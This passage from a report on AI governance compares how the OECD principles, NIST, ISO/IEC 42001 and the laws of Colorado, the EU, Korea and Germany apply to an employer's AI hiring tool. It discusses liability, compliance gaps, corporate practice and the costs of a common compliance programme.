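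**Liability.** In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the company failed to explain 200 rejections and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4 million. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they can sue for discrimination under older ones. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaching an employer's duties under the AI Act depends on the company's worldwide turnover. In Korea, the maximum fine for failing to give notice is about $20,000 in total.

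**Credit for following a framework.** The legal benefit of following a framework varies by jurisdiction and can disappear when the law changes. Colorado's 2024 Act would have given companies a legal defence if they followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. GLACIS (2026), which sells compliance services, reports that the 2026 law omits this defence. Texas still has a narrower defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. In the EU, companies can benefit from a presumption of compliance if they follow standards that the EU has formally recognised for the AI Act, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give them that presumption.

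### Following the principles and breaking the law

The company could follow every OECD principle and still act illegally. The principles describe good results in general terms, whereas a statute may also set a date, require a document or give someone a veto. The hiring tool could cause problems in several ways:

- The company sends rejected applicants in Colorado a full and honest explanation after 40 days. Principle 1.3 has no deadline, but the state's limit is 30 days.
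- It consults its German staff about the tool and then introduces it over their objections. Where a works council (an elected body that represents employees) exists, German law may require its consent to the selection criteria.
- The vendor adds a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, and the company tells applicants about it. The EU has banned most such systems in the workplace since February 2025, and the Commission applies the ban to recruitment.

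A company can also comply with the law but fall short of the OECD principles. If the company shows that its recruiters reached an independent decision, Colorado's law no longer requires it to explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant. Principle 1.3 still calls for giving people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it, so a company that has promised to follow the principles should give the explanation anyway.

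### How companies use these texts

Companies can use the OECD principles, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a shared vocabulary, a baseline of controls, a promise to customers or just a citation in a report. There is little public evidence on how common each use is, because companies publish their policies far more readily than records showing whether staff follow them.

The OECD cites a study of digital inclusion by the World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies' effects on society. By 2023, 47 of the 150 companies in the study (31%) had published AI principles. Investors had been pressing companies without principles to publish them, and 14 more did so, evidently in response. These figures do not show whether personnel departments use the principles.

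What a company says it does can differ widely from the controls it has in place. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what 16 AI companies had promised the White House. They also warn that a company can claim to take part in a voluntary scheme without carrying out its recommendations. Their study covers AI developers, but employers may have a similar problem. Staney often hears talent managers say that they keep a "human in the loop", but knows few teams that could prove it.

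A JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers, which Staney also cites, suggests one reason. Of those who used several AI systems, 59% said delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said this appeared in their job description or goals. Employers who have not assigned oversight will find it hard to show that anyone does it properly. ISO/IEC 42001 can help, since an auditor will ask who is responsible.

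Contracts give the texts more practical effect. The OECD reports that business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they buy, though it gives no figures. It suggests screening suppliers in advance and writing expectations into contracts. Colorado will require vendors to give employers documents on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and to tell them about important updates. The manufacturer could ask for the same documents in its German and Korean contracts. A clause that only requires the vendor to "align with the OECD principles" would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides could reasonably disagree about what it means.

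### Does a common core save money?

There is very little evidence that a common core lowers costs, although it seems likely. The OECD gives no figures for its claim that companies can avoid retrofitting systems for each region, and governments have not supplied them either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber wants lighter and later rules, so it has an interest in stressing the cost, but its request for figures is reasonable.

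How much time a company saves depends on how much of the work can serve every country. Suppose separate teams in three countries would each need 300 hours to build the controls for the hiring tool, or 900 hours in total. If 200 of those 300 hours could serve all three countries, the company would spend 200 hours once and 100 hours in each country, for a total of 500. If only 50 hours could, the total would be 800, and meetings between the three offices might take up much of the 100 hours saved.

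A company can probably use the same inventory and bias test in several countries, but Colorado's deadlines and a German works council's consent have to be handled locally. CeSIA's comparison of the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire with EU rules comes closest to measuring how much work can be shared. However, it counted questions rather than hours, and one unmatched question could take more work than ten matched ones. A better study would record the hours that similar companies spend with and without a common programme.

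A common core can also add costs. The company may pay for certification that no regulator requires, or carry out a detailed assessment of a tool that it uses only in a country with few rules. And a mistake in a shared control will affect every country at once.

### The weakest standard or the strictest

Critics of interoperability fear that companies will settle on the weakest standard that every framework accepts. The manufacturer could publish a short notice, name a responsible manager and call this its global programme. It could then list something under almost every heading in the OECD's tables, but a rejected applicant in a country without a specific law would get no explanation or review.

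Defenders of a common programme reply that many companies apply the strictest rule everywhere, because a single procedure is simpler to run and staff make fewer mistakes with it. When the strictest rule is the EU's, this is called the de facto Brussels effect. Companies might plausibly extend the notice to applicants in this way, since doing so costs almost nothing, but there is only weak evidence that they extend expensive protections.

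No single jurisdiction has the strictest rule on every point. For the hiring tool, the EU has the heaviest requirements for the vendor's documents, Colorado has the most precise deadlines, and German law gives employees' representatives the most power. A company would have to choose the strictest provision for each control, and even this can fail for its records when one country requires data that another wants deleted.

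Companies will probably do some of each, since they have good reason to apply cheap controls worldwide and costly ones, such as a human review without AI, only where the law requires them. To learn which approach a company has taken, an outsider could ask what happens to a rejected applicant in the country with the fewest rules.
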